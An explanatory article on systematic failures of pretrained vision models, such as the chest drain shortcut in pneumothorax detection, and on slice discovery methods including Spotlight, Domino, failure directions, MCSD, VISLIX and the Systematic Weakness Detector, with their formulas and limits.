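# Systematic failures in pretrained computer vision models and what they mean for reuse

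## What makes a failure of a pretrained vision model systematic?

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that one group has trained on a large collection of images and published for others to use. The users often lack the images and computing power to train such a model themselves, so they download the checkpoint, the file that holds the network's trained weights, and build on it. A hospital might adapt it to classify X-rays, and a carmaker might adapt it to detect pedestrians. Every such model makes mistakes. Many have no evident pattern, but some recur on one recognisable kind of image, such as images of people in hats or of pedestrians half hidden behind a parked car. A recurring pattern like this is a systematic failure, and everyone who downloads the checkpoint starts out with it.

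### How people reuse a pretrained model

Most checkpoints come from online hubs, of which Hugging Face is the best known. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) counted 22,055 models there under four common vision tasks, 17,011 of them for image classification. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models of all kinds, about 0.01% of the total, made up 49.6% of all downloads. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one automated script can fetch the same file thousands of times. Still, a flaw in one popular checkpoint can plausibly reach many systems.

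It may also stay there for a while. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects that load pretrained models, usually with a single function call. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed their ordinary software libraries. When they did make a change, they mostly added a model and left the old ones in place. (The sample covers language models as well as vision models.)

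For reuse, a vision network can be divided into two parts. The encoder, or backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers, and a much smaller output layer turns those numbers into an answer such as "cat". Frozen reuse keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only a new output layer, while full fine-tuning continues to train all the weights on the new task. Frozen reuse takes less compute to train, and a single pass through the encoder can serve several tasks. But it limits what the user can correct. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a pedestrian in dark clothing and for an empty patch of shadow, no output layer can separate the two. Full fine-tuning can, in principle, change the encoder so that the numbers differ.

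Whether an encoder is more accurate when frozen or fine-tuned depends on the task. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presented a family of encoders from Meta that reached state-of-the-art results in object detection and image segmentation while frozen. *SIGMA* (2026), however, reports that encoders of this general type often did worse at object detection when frozen. Frozen encoders also seem to work less well on medical images. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and fine-tuned models on seven chest X-ray datasets. The frozen features of the largest DINOv3 model, with seven billion weights, did worse than fully fine-tuned networks about eighty times smaller, likely because none of the checkpoints had been pretrained on medical images.

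### ImageNet, CelebA and CLIP

Two image collections and one model turn up throughout research on systematic failures.

ImageNet is a 2009 database of labelled photographs whose categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. A model "trained on ImageNet" has usually been trained only on ImageNet-1k, a subset made for a 2012 competition, with 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this subset is used in real applications mostly for pretraining, and that more than 100 of its classes are breeds of dog. A network pretrained on it may later be used for a very different task, such as finding pedestrians.

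CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as eyeglasses or a hat. These labels are metadata, meaning that they describe an image beyond the label the task requires. They make CelebA convenient for research because researchers can measure a classifier's error rate on people in hats by selecting those photographs and counting the errors.

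CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. To classify an image without further training, a user writes a few candidate descriptions ("a photo of a person wearing a hat", "a photo of a person with no hat") and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the image's. CLIP was the most downloaded vision model among the large publishers surveyed in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), so its failures spread widely. Researchers also use CLIP to describe the images on which other models fail.

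### How an average hides a slice

A vision model has a systematic failure when its error rate on a slice of the data is clearly above its average. A slice is a group of images, or of objects within images, that share a describable property, such as the vintage cars in a collection of car photographs.

Published definitions differ slightly in what they compare the slice with. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares the error rate in the slice with that on the whole test set. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares performance in the slice with performance outside it, and requires a gap larger than a margin ε that depends on the application. In its experiments, the margin was ten percentage points of accuracy. For small slices, the two comparisons give nearly the same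 result.

The definition needs the shared property because, as Gannamaneni and colleagues point out, anyone can produce a group with a 100% error rate by collecting all the images that the model got wrong. Such a group provides no new information. A slice such as "pedestrians in dark clothing" is informative because engineers can use it to predict how the model will perform on images nobody has tested yet. They can also use it to decide which further images to collect, and they can check it against the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

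Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether such slices exist. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 test images with 95% accuracy, which leaves 500 errors. Among the images is a slice of 200 with an error rate of 60%. The slice then holds 120 of the errors, and the other 9,800 images hold 380, an error rate of 3.9%. If the model's errors fell on images at random, the slice would contain about ten. In general, when a slice makes up a share $w$ of the test set, the overall error rate is

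$$e = w \cdot e_{\text{slice}} + (1-w) \cdot e_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $w$ is 0.02, so accuracy on the slice can change the average by at most two percentage points. If accuracy on the other images stayed the same, a model that got every image in the slice right would score 96.2%, compared with 94.2% for one that got them all wrong. Someone choosing between two checkpoints on a leaderboard would hardly notice the difference.

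For reuse, the more troubling number is $w$, because it describes the publisher's test set and may be quite different where the model is reused. If the slice is images taken at night, and a user installs the model on a camera that takes 30% of its pictures at night, the overall error rate rises from 5% to about 21%, even though the two error rates stay the same.

### The usual causes

The simplest cause is that the training data contained too few examples of a group. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes an audit of a ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, pretrained on ImageNet. A slice discovery method, an algorithm that searches test data for systematic failures, found that the model tended to miss race cars and cars photographed from the inside. Both kinds of picture are rare, which the researchers suggested as the cause but did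 not test by retraining. They also noted that the seriousness of the failure depends on the user, since a developer of self-driving cars can probably tolerate missed car interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster could not tolerate missed race cars.

A second cause is a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* contains an extreme example. In its pooled collection of eye photographs, all the images of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, came from a source that stored them 1,024 pixels wide. The images of the six other classes were 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width correctly sorted 11,221 of 11,223 images into diabetic retinopathy or not. A network trained on such a pool can score very well by detecting traces of an image's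 source. It would then probably fail on images of diabetic retinopathy from the other source, and a test set drawn from the same pool would not reveal this failure because it would contain no such images.

The third cause is overlapping or wrong labels, in which case the fault may lie in the test and not in the model. ImageNet-1k has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", which most people now use as words for the same object. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran an open reproduction of CLIP on the images labelled "laptop", and it classified 35.8% of them as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". The "notebook" predictions count as errors under the official labels. ImageNet's labelling process partly explains such problems, because crowd workers saw an image with one proposed label and only had to confirm that the object was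 present, without seeing the alternatives.

Label errors in ImageNet extend beyond a few awkward pairs of classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet-1k validation set with trained annotators and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. So when a network has a high error rate on a slice of ImageNet, someone has to check the labels before attributing the errors to the network.

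### The chest drain case

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) made the problem widely known, though the models it studied are no longer current. The researchers examined a published checkpoint that reproduced a well-known chest X-ray classifier from 2017. They used the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups within a class that affect a model's performance.

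One of the model's tasks was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The dataset did not record drains, so a radiologist labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set for them. The researchers then compared the model's AUC on cases with and without drains. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

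| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, and the model's results on these images raised its overall score. Patients with a drain are already being treated and face much less danger. The model did far worse on patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who would benefit most from a detector. This spurious correlation is especially unfortunate because the drain is a reliable sign of the disease but is present mainly when detection is no longer needed.

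The same study found gaps elsewhere. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of those that a radiologist had described as subtle. The researchers pointed to a different cause for this gap, visual features that are hard to pick out. The difference was statistically significant, but with 38 subtle fractures in the test set, it amounts to about four missed cases. On X-rays of bones and joints in the arm and hand, a model that sorted images into normal and abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, where the original labels had marked only 60% of the cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged this systematic gap unlikely to matter in the clinic, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or surprising finding.

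Recent work suggests that newer models still have this problem. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and used an algorithm to group the test images. They repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. The dataset included 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, but splitting the images by those attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low. The algorithm's groups did not match the recorded attributes either, so the researchers knew which images the model got wrong but could not say what those images had in common.

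## How are failures found when the images carry no descriptions?

A radiologist found the chest drain pattern by reading through the model's mistakes. Few users of a checkpoint have an expert available to do that, and an expert can still overlook a pattern. Slice discovery methods automate the search. They need a trained model and labelled test images but no metadata, and they return groups of images on which the model does badly. A person usually still has to look at each group and decide what its images share.

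Sorting images by how badly the model did on them is not enough to find systematic failures. d'Eon and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Spotlight*, ranking images by a pretrained ImageNet classifier's loss, which is high when the model gives an image's label a low probability. The images with the highest loss had little in common, and many had odd labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel in a tree with a piece of pizza.

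### The formal problem

Take a trained model $h$, an image $X$ with label $Y$, and a loss $\ell$. Let $S=1$ if the image belongs to a certain slice and $S=0$ if it does not. The model fails systematically on the slice if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=1] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=0] + \varepsilon$$

In words, the expected loss inside the slice exceeds the expected loss outside it by more than the margin $\varepsilon$. (Eyuboglu and colleagues write the condition with accuracy, so their inequality is reversed.) A slice discovery method takes the model and a labelled dataset and returns a set of slicing functions $\psi$. Each function takes an image and its label and returns 1 if the image belongs to its slice and 0 otherwise.

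Nothing in the inequality requires the images to resemble each other. Eyuboglu and colleagues add that requirement by assuming a list of true slices, each of which matches a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. A method succeeds if, for every true slice $S^{(u)}$, it returns some group $\psi^{(v)}$ that consists largely of members of that slice:

$$P\left(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\right) > \beta$$

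The threshold $\beta$ applies only to the group's purity, so a group that contains only a small part of the slice can still count as a success.

This criterion works in experiments where researchers have planted the slices themselves. Nobody has a list of the slices for a real model, so an algorithm needs a substitute for the expert's judgement. The usual substitute is closeness between embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces for images. Encoders tend to give similar images similar numbers, so images with close embeddings probably share some visible property. This tendency is observed in practice but not guaranteed, and d'Eon and colleagues wrote that they did not know how much it depends on a network's architecture or training.

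The search also needs images that the model was not trained on. Networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few errors left there reveal little about errors on new images (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*).

### Spotlight: a region of high loss

Spotlight takes two things for each test image: the model's loss, and the embedding from the model's own last hidden layer, just before the output. It then places a ball with a soft edge in the space of embeddings and moves it to where the loss is highest. If the ball has centre $\mu$ and precision $\tau$, an image with embedding $x_i$ receives the weight

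$$k_i = \max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\ 0\right)$$

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. The algorithm chooses $\mu$ and $\tau$ to solve

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i \ge S_{\min}$$

The quantity on the left is the average loss inside the ball. Without the minimum size $S_{\min}$, the ball could shrink around the single image with the highest loss. The search starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and tightens it step by step. Each spotlight took d'Eon and colleagues less than a minute on one graphics processor. To find another failure, the algorithm lowers the loss of each image in proportion to its weight in the previous ball and repeats the search. The output is a weighted set of images for a person to scan.

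The user has to choose the minimum spotlight size by hand. In tests on photographs of faces, d'Eon and colleagues found that spotlights of about 0.1% of the data were too small to show a common trait, while spotlights of about 10% included too many images that the model handled well. They settled on 2% for vision models. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, so a 2% spotlight contains 1,000 images, and a failure confined to one class would make up at most a twentieth of it. The spotlights they found on ImageNet spanned many classes, as this would suggest.

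Spotlight also depends on the embedding of the model under test, which may reflect the same flaw that causes the errors. Suppose a network has learned to tell water birds from land birds by the background. Its embedding will mostly describe backgrounds, so a land bird photographed over water will lie next to the water birds, and a ball around the errors will also take in many correctly classified images. d'Eon and colleagues raised this concern, but experiments by Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that it is less serious than it sounds. Their own algorithm did much worse on rare and mislabelled groups with the tested model's embeddings than with other embeddings, but the gap was far smaller for spurious correlations. A plausible reason is that a model has to encode any feature it relies on somewhere.

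### Domino: a mixture model over images and errors

For each image, Domino uses the CLIP embedding $z_i$, the true label $y_i$ and the tested model's prediction $\hat y_i$. It needs nothing else from the tested model, so it also works on a model that users can reach only through an online service.

The algorithm treats the dataset as a mixture of hidden groups, 25 in the published experiments. Each group has a typical region of CLIP's space, described by a normal distribution, as well as a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. Domino fits all of these together by maximising

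$$L=\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ means that the image belongs to group $j$. The fitting alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each image is to belong to each group, and then updates the description of each group to match.

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a simpler approach, adding the loss to the embedding as one more number, often failed, probably because the loss had too little influence among so many other numbers. They set $\gamma$ to 10, which gives the labels and predictions much more weight. If the prediction "bird" has a probability of 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in another, the ratio of 1.8 becomes about 357 when raised to the tenth power. A lower $\gamma$ gives groups that look more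 alike but may not be failures, and a higher $\gamma$ gives groups that are more likely to be failures but look less alike.

Domino's results also depend on its starting groups. Each starts with images drawn almost entirely from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of true and predicted label. One group might start with the birds that the model called "not a bird". When the researchers started from ordinary clusters of embeddings instead, the resulting groups mixed errors with correct predictions.

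After fitting, Domino keeps the groups whose mix of predictions differs most from their mix of true labels. A group in which the model mistook cats for dogs as often as dogs for cats would therefore score zero despite its errors, although such a group is less likely because Domino starts each group from a single cell of the confusion matrix.

Finally, the algorithm describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. For a group of vintage cars, this should remove what all cars have in common and leave what sets the vintage ones apart. Domino then returns the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the remainder. For ImageNet, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that subtracts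 the class average before clustering, so that the clusters reflect an object's surroundings more than the object. The method replaces the fixed list of phrases with a generative vision-language model, which takes a collage of images from each cluster and describes it in five words.

Domino does worst on rare groups and on failures that are only weakly present in the data. On spurious correlations, sorting the images by confusion matrix cell beat Domino's mixture model in some experiments, so it is worth trying that simpler check first. CLIP embeds specialised images poorly, so for chest X-rays the researchers trained their own encoders on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. One of these encoders used 89,651 such pairs, and many users have no comparable dataset.

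### Failure directions: a line between right and wrong

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) also uses CLIP instead of the tested model's own embedding, but for a different reason. A network that has memorised the few images of old women in its training data may embed them quite differently from images of old women it has never seen, so the two sets would not form one group.

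Their method handles one class at a time. It takes the CLIP embeddings $x_i$ of held-out images from that class and marks each with $c_i=+1$ if the tested model classified it correctly and $c_i=-1$ if not. It then trains a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\left(0,\ 1-c_i(w^{\top}x_i+b)\right)$$

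The first term favours a wide margin, the second penalises points that fall inside it or on the wrong side, and $C$ sets the balance between them. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points from the hard images towards the easy ones. The value $w^{\top}x+b$ measures how far an image lies along this direction, and the images with the most negative values are the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

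Jain and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier that sorted CelebA faces into "old" and "young". They had trained it on data with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. For the class "old", the most negative images were all women and the most positive were all men. The direction reflected the planted correlation even though the method used no gender labels.

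To put a direction into words, the method starts from a general caption such as "a photo of a person" and a list of more specific ones. If $r$ is the CLIP embedding of the general caption and $c$ that of a specific one, it scores the difference

$$d_c = \frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

with the same linear classifier and returns the caption with the most negative score. Only the added detail affects the choice, such as "who is wearing a hat".

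Unlike Spotlight and Domino, the linear classifier method has a built-in measure of whether the tested model's errors follow a pattern. If the classifier can predict errors on images it was not fitted to, the errors share some feature. If it does no better than chance, they probably have no simple pattern in CLIP's space. In the CelebA experiments, the classifier's score rose as the researchers strengthened the planted correlation.

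The method's main weakness is that it finds only one direction per class. A class may have several unrelated failures, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only the most prominent. The captions come from a hand-built list, so the method cannot accurately describe a failure missing from that list. It also needs enough errors to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a normally trained network reached 93% accuracy and made so few errors that the researchers' main experiment used a weaker network, trained on a fifth of the data.

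Sometimes the extreme images are a better clue than any caption. When the method was applied to a chest X-ray model, the images it flagged in the class "no effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) looked blurred and dim. The researchers suspected that the position in which the X-rays were taken was the cause, and checked the records. Front-to-back X-rays, which are usually less clear and do not require the patient to stand, made up 38% of the class but 60% of the flagged images.

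### Manifold compactness: coherence as a graph

The methods so far encourage coherence indirectly, through the shape of a ball, a normal distribution or a flat boundary. Yu and colleagues wanted to measure it directly, and argue that ordinary distance is a poor basis for this. Blond men are a narrower group than blond people, so their embeddings should vary less if variance tracked coherence. But in CelebA, the variance of the CLIP embeddings was higher for blond men (39.6) than for blond people (36.2).

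Their alternative rests on the idea that embeddings lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the full space. Two points can then be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. To approximate distance along the surface, the method connects each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in CLIP's space, with $k=10$, and sets $q_{ij}=1$ if image $j$ is one of the neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice $S$ is

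$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S} q_{ij}$$

Compactness is the number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, averaged over the images in the slice. On CelebA's blond class, the new method found a slice with a compactness of 8.09, compared with 6.07 for Domino's slice and 5.71 for Spotlight's. Compactness can be compared fairly only between slices of the same size, since a slice of five images cannot contain all ten of an image's nearest neighbours.

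The search algorithm, called MCSD, gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

The first sum grows with the loss of the chosen images and the second with the links between them, while $\lambda$ sets the balance. The slice consists of the $\alpha n$ images with the largest weights, where $n$ is the number of images. Because every image has exactly $k$ links to neighbours, maximising the links inside the slice also minimises the links that leave it, making the slice both dense and well separated. The algorithm needs only a loss for each image, so it also works for tasks other than classification.

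As with Spotlight, the user has to set the size, and the results are sensitive to it. The model's accuracy on the blond class was 76.4% overall, but in the discovered slice it was 19.2% when $\alpha$ was 0.01 and 67.7% when $\alpha$ was 0.3. Varying $\lambda$ between 0 and 3 gave slice accuracies from 18.1% to 45.1%. MCSD is also slower than Domino, taking 171 seconds rather than 26 to process 16,811 images, and it finds one slice at a time.

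MCSD maximises compactness, so its high compactness scores are expected. It also recovered planted slices better than its rivals, which is stronger evidence for the method. But compactness measures closeness between CLIP embeddings, and if CLIP does not encode a property, such as a subtle sign of disease, no graph built on its embeddings can recover that property. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids general embeddings by clustering a model's scores for named concepts, but someone must first annotate images with those concepts and train a special type of model to predict them.

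### VISLIX: from whole images to single objects

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. In a single street scene, it may detect one car, miss another and mistake a bus for a car. A single embedding of the whole scene cannot separate these outcomes, so *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) embeds each detection separately, together with its surroundings.

A detection usually counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is more than half of the total area they cover. This rule gives true positives (objects found), false positives (boxes with no matching object) and false negatives (objects missed). For each of these, VISLIX cuts out the box and a context region twice its size. It takes three slightly different crops of each, embeds them with the image encoder of BLIP-2, a vision-language model, and averages the results. It then joins the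 average for the box to the average for the context to form the final embedding. In one example, a car detector had marked three barrels as a car. The box alone shows barrels, but the context shows that they are in the sidecar of a motorcycle, which probably explains the mistake.

VISLIX then compresses the embeddings of the errors to ten dimensions and runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. For a car detector with 186 false positives and 209 false negatives, this produced 13 slices.

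Clustering only the errors shows where they are numerous, but not where they are frequent. A detector may make many errors on city streets because most of the pictures show city streets. VISLIX therefore adds nearby true positives to each slice. It calculates the average distance from each error in the slice to its nearest neighbour in the slice, and uses this as a cut-off, adding any true positive that is closer than that to at least one of the errors. It then calculates precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found) for the combined set. These figures are estimates because they depend on the cut-off. A very tight cluster has a small cut-off and may admit few true positives, which would make the slice look worse than it is.

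To explain a slice, a language model asks a vision-language model questions about the image behind each error. The language model then explains each error and condenses these explanations into a short one for the slice. Six engineers who work on driver assistance agreed with 65% of the explanations and disagreed with 14%. Some explanations were invented. According to one, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but it is more likely that they hid part of the dog. The system also had trouble with small objects, whose context region may be too small to show much. The clustering can also miss a slice. One engineer noticed a dense patch on the plot of a person detector's errors that the algorithm had not marked. It contained people with horses, and the detector's precision there was only 0.32.

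In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that clusters of embeddings can capture failures that depend on relations between objects, such as one object hiding another. They also object that VISLIX measures errors per image. That objection is only partly right, since Yan and colleagues count individual detections when they find slices and use all the objects in an image only when they test a retrained detector.

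GH-ESD reverses the order of the search by starting with a language model, which proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and adds others based on captions of the actual images. A vision-language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each condition. A condition counts as a failure if the error rate rises with the score. In the default version, Zhang and colleagues fit a slope to each of many small windows of objects and keep the steepest. A window may hold as few as five objects, so a steep slope can easily arise by chance. Their alternative, a rank correlation with a significance threshold, therefore looks safer.

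## How can the search be tied to attributes that engineers can name?

Most slice discovery methods find a group of images first and name it afterwards, and the name may be of little use. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on a classifier that was supposed to recognise a person in every CelebA photograph. The first group Domino returned held 11,726 photographs and 64% of all the classifier's errors, and one of the suggested descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person". Engineers can't use that description to decide which images to collect. With the researchers' own algorithm, the Systematic Weakness Detector, engineers first list the attributes they care about, and the algorithm then searches only groups that those attributes can describe.

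### Turning images into a table

The detector builds a table with one row for each object. Its columns come from at least part of the operational design domain. For pedestrians, Gannamaneni and colleagues used gender, skin colour, age, clothing colour, blur, occlusion and size, a selection inspired by a published catalogue of attributes for automated driving. For railway images, they added a column for construction workers, who often appear beside the tracks. Size has ten levels, and every other attribute has two, such as "young" and "adult" for age.

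CLIP fills in most of the table. For each pedestrian, the algorithm cuts the person out of the scene, pads the crop to a square so that CLIP's preprocessing does not distort it, and uses CLIP to pick the description that fits best. CLIP is not needed for size, which follows from the box around the pedestrian, or for occlusion in the one dataset that already records it. The last column holds the tested model's error, which is 1 if the model missed the pedestrian and 0 if it found them. The algorithm needs nothing else from the model, so it can test a model whose weights and training are unknown.

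The researchers left out very small pedestrians because neither CLIP nor a person can judge the age of a figure a few pixels tall. Small size also correlates so strongly with errors that it could have masked the effects of the other attributes. The choice is sensible, but it means the results cover only larger figures, most of them near the camera.

### Searching every combination

To search the table, the detector uses an algorithm that Sagadeeva and Boehm presented in *SliceLine* (2021) for ordinary data tables. A slice here is a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "adult" and "dark clothing". If $D$ is the whole dataset, $|S|$ the number of objects in slice $S$, and $\bar e$ an average error rate, the slice's score is

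$$\text{score}(S)=\alpha\,\frac{\bar e_S-\bar e_D}{\bar e_D}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|}$$

The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.95. A slice with 5% of the data and three times the average error rate then scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. A slice with 20% of the data and twice the average error rate ranks lower, at 0.75. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the order would be reversed and both scores would be negative.

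SliceLine keeps only slices that have a positive score and contain at least 1% of the data. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, a slice of exactly 1% needs an error rate of about 6.2 times the average to score above zero. A small group can therefore have an error rate well above average and never appear in the output, which matters if the rare group is the dangerous one.

Within these rules, the search always returns the highest-scoring slices in the table, whereas Domino's results depend on its starting groups. Sagadeeva and Boehm made this practical for large tables by using the fact that adding a condition can never make a slice larger or increase its total errors. The algorithm can therefore calculate the best score that any narrower slice could reach, and skip all the narrower slices if that score is too low. Gannamaneni and colleagues didn't need to skip any slices because they stopped at pairs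 of conditions, and nine two-valued attributes give only 18 single conditions and 144 pairs.

### Correcting for wrong labels

The weak point is CLIP's labelling, which the researchers tested by checking 60 crops by hand for each value of each attribute. CLIP's "female" labels were right 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, but its "young" labels in railway images were right only 42% of the time. In Cityscapes street scenes, it recognised an estimated 23% of the pedestrians in bright clothing and labelled the rest as wearing dark clothing.

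Such mistakes usually make a failure look milder than it is, because the labelled group contains objects that do not belong there. If the error rates of the labels are known, however, the dilution can be undone. Let $p$ be the precision of the tag, the share of tagged objects that really have the attribute. Let $q$ be the share of untagged objects that really lack it. Write $e_S$ and $e_{\neg S}$ for the tested model's true error rates with and without the attribute, and $e_C$ and $e_{\neg C}$ for the rates observed in the tagged and untagged groups. Each observed group is a mixture:

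$$e_C = p\,e_S+(1-p)\,e_{\neg S}$$

$$e_{\neg C} = (1-q)\,e_S+q\,e_{\neg S}$$

These equations contain an assumption of independence. They treat objects with the attribute as equally hard for the tested model whether CLIP tagged them correctly or not, and likewise for objects without it. Multiplying the first equation by $q$ and the second by $1-p$, and then subtracting, removes $e_{\neg S}$ and leaves

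$$e_S=\frac{q\,e_C-(1-p)\,e_{\neg C}}{p+q-1}$$

Suppose the model has an error rate of 0.33 in the tagged group and 0.04 outside it, and that the two precisions are 0.70 and 0.95. The corrected error rate is

$$e_S=\frac{0.95\times0.33-0.30\times0.04}{0.70+0.95-1}=\frac{0.3015}{0.65}\approx0.46$$

So the failure is considerably worse than the 0.33 in the table. The corrected rate is still approximate, because a precision near 0.70 estimated from 60 crops has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Shifting $p$ by that much in either direction gives corrected rates between about 0.43 and 0.51.

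The correction becomes unreliable when $p+q$ is close to 1. The attribute is then about as common among untagged objects as among tagged ones, so the tag carries almost no information, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. With precisions of 0.30 and 0.75, for example, observed error rates of 0.10 and 0.08 give a corrected rate of 0.38. If the first observed rate were 0.11 instead, a difference that could easily be chance, the corrected rate would be 0.53. That one-point change moves the corrected rate by 15 points, compared with 1.5 points in the earlier example.

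The detector discards slices whose denominator is too small. On CelebA, the uncorrected search ranked people with hats and pale skin as the worst slice, but the detector rejected it because CLIP is poor at judging whether skin is pale. Among the pedestrian attributes, blur in the driving-scene dataset BDD100K came closest to the limit, with precisions of 0.71 and 0.48 and a denominator of 0.19.

Results for pairs of attributes are less reliable. Checking 60 crops for every pair would take too long, so the algorithm assumes that CLIP's mistakes on the two attributes are unrelated and multiplies the precisions. The denominators multiply as well, so two attributes that each have a comfortably large denominator of 0.65 have a combined denominator of 0.42.

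Independence is also doubtful for a single attribute. A dark or half-hidden figure can fool both CLIP and the pedestrian detector, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the two kinds of error are not always independent. Their full equation has two extra terms for this, but the algorithm leaves them out because estimating them would take a lot of human labelling. In the worked example, leaving them out would make the corrected rate more than four points too high if the objects CLIP tagged by mistake had an error rate ten points higher than that of the other objects without the attribute.

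CelebA's own labels make it possible to check the correction. For the detector's top seven slices, all involving hats, the correction reduced the average difference between the estimated and true error rates from 0.16 to 0.10. It worked well for women in hats, raising the estimate from 0.38 to 0.61, when the true rate was 0.69. For people with hats and no beard, it raised the estimate from 0.33 to 0.69, but the true rate was 0.51, so an underestimate became an equally large overestimate. The corrected rate was too high for six of the seven slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error rate is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable when the aim is to find failures, but less helpful to a team deciding which failure to fix first.

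Because the correction can add mistakes as well as remove them, the detector runs SliceLine on both the raw and the corrected error rates and merges the two lists. In tests on artificial tables with planted failures, the raw list did as well as the merged one when the labels were good. When the labels were bad, the raw list included only the few strongest failures, while the merged list included most of the planted failures and some false alarms.

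### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Someone has to write the list for the detector. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write it. The model works from automatic captions for ordinary photographs and from radiologists' reports for medical images.

For each class, LADDER averages the tested classifier's embeddings of the images the classifier got right, then subtracts the average for those it misclassified. The difference should reflect whatever the correctly classified images have and the others lack. To describe this difference in words, LADDER uses a linear map, fitted beforehand, to convert it to the embedding space of CLIP or a medical equivalent, and retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to the result. For collapsed lungs, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes.

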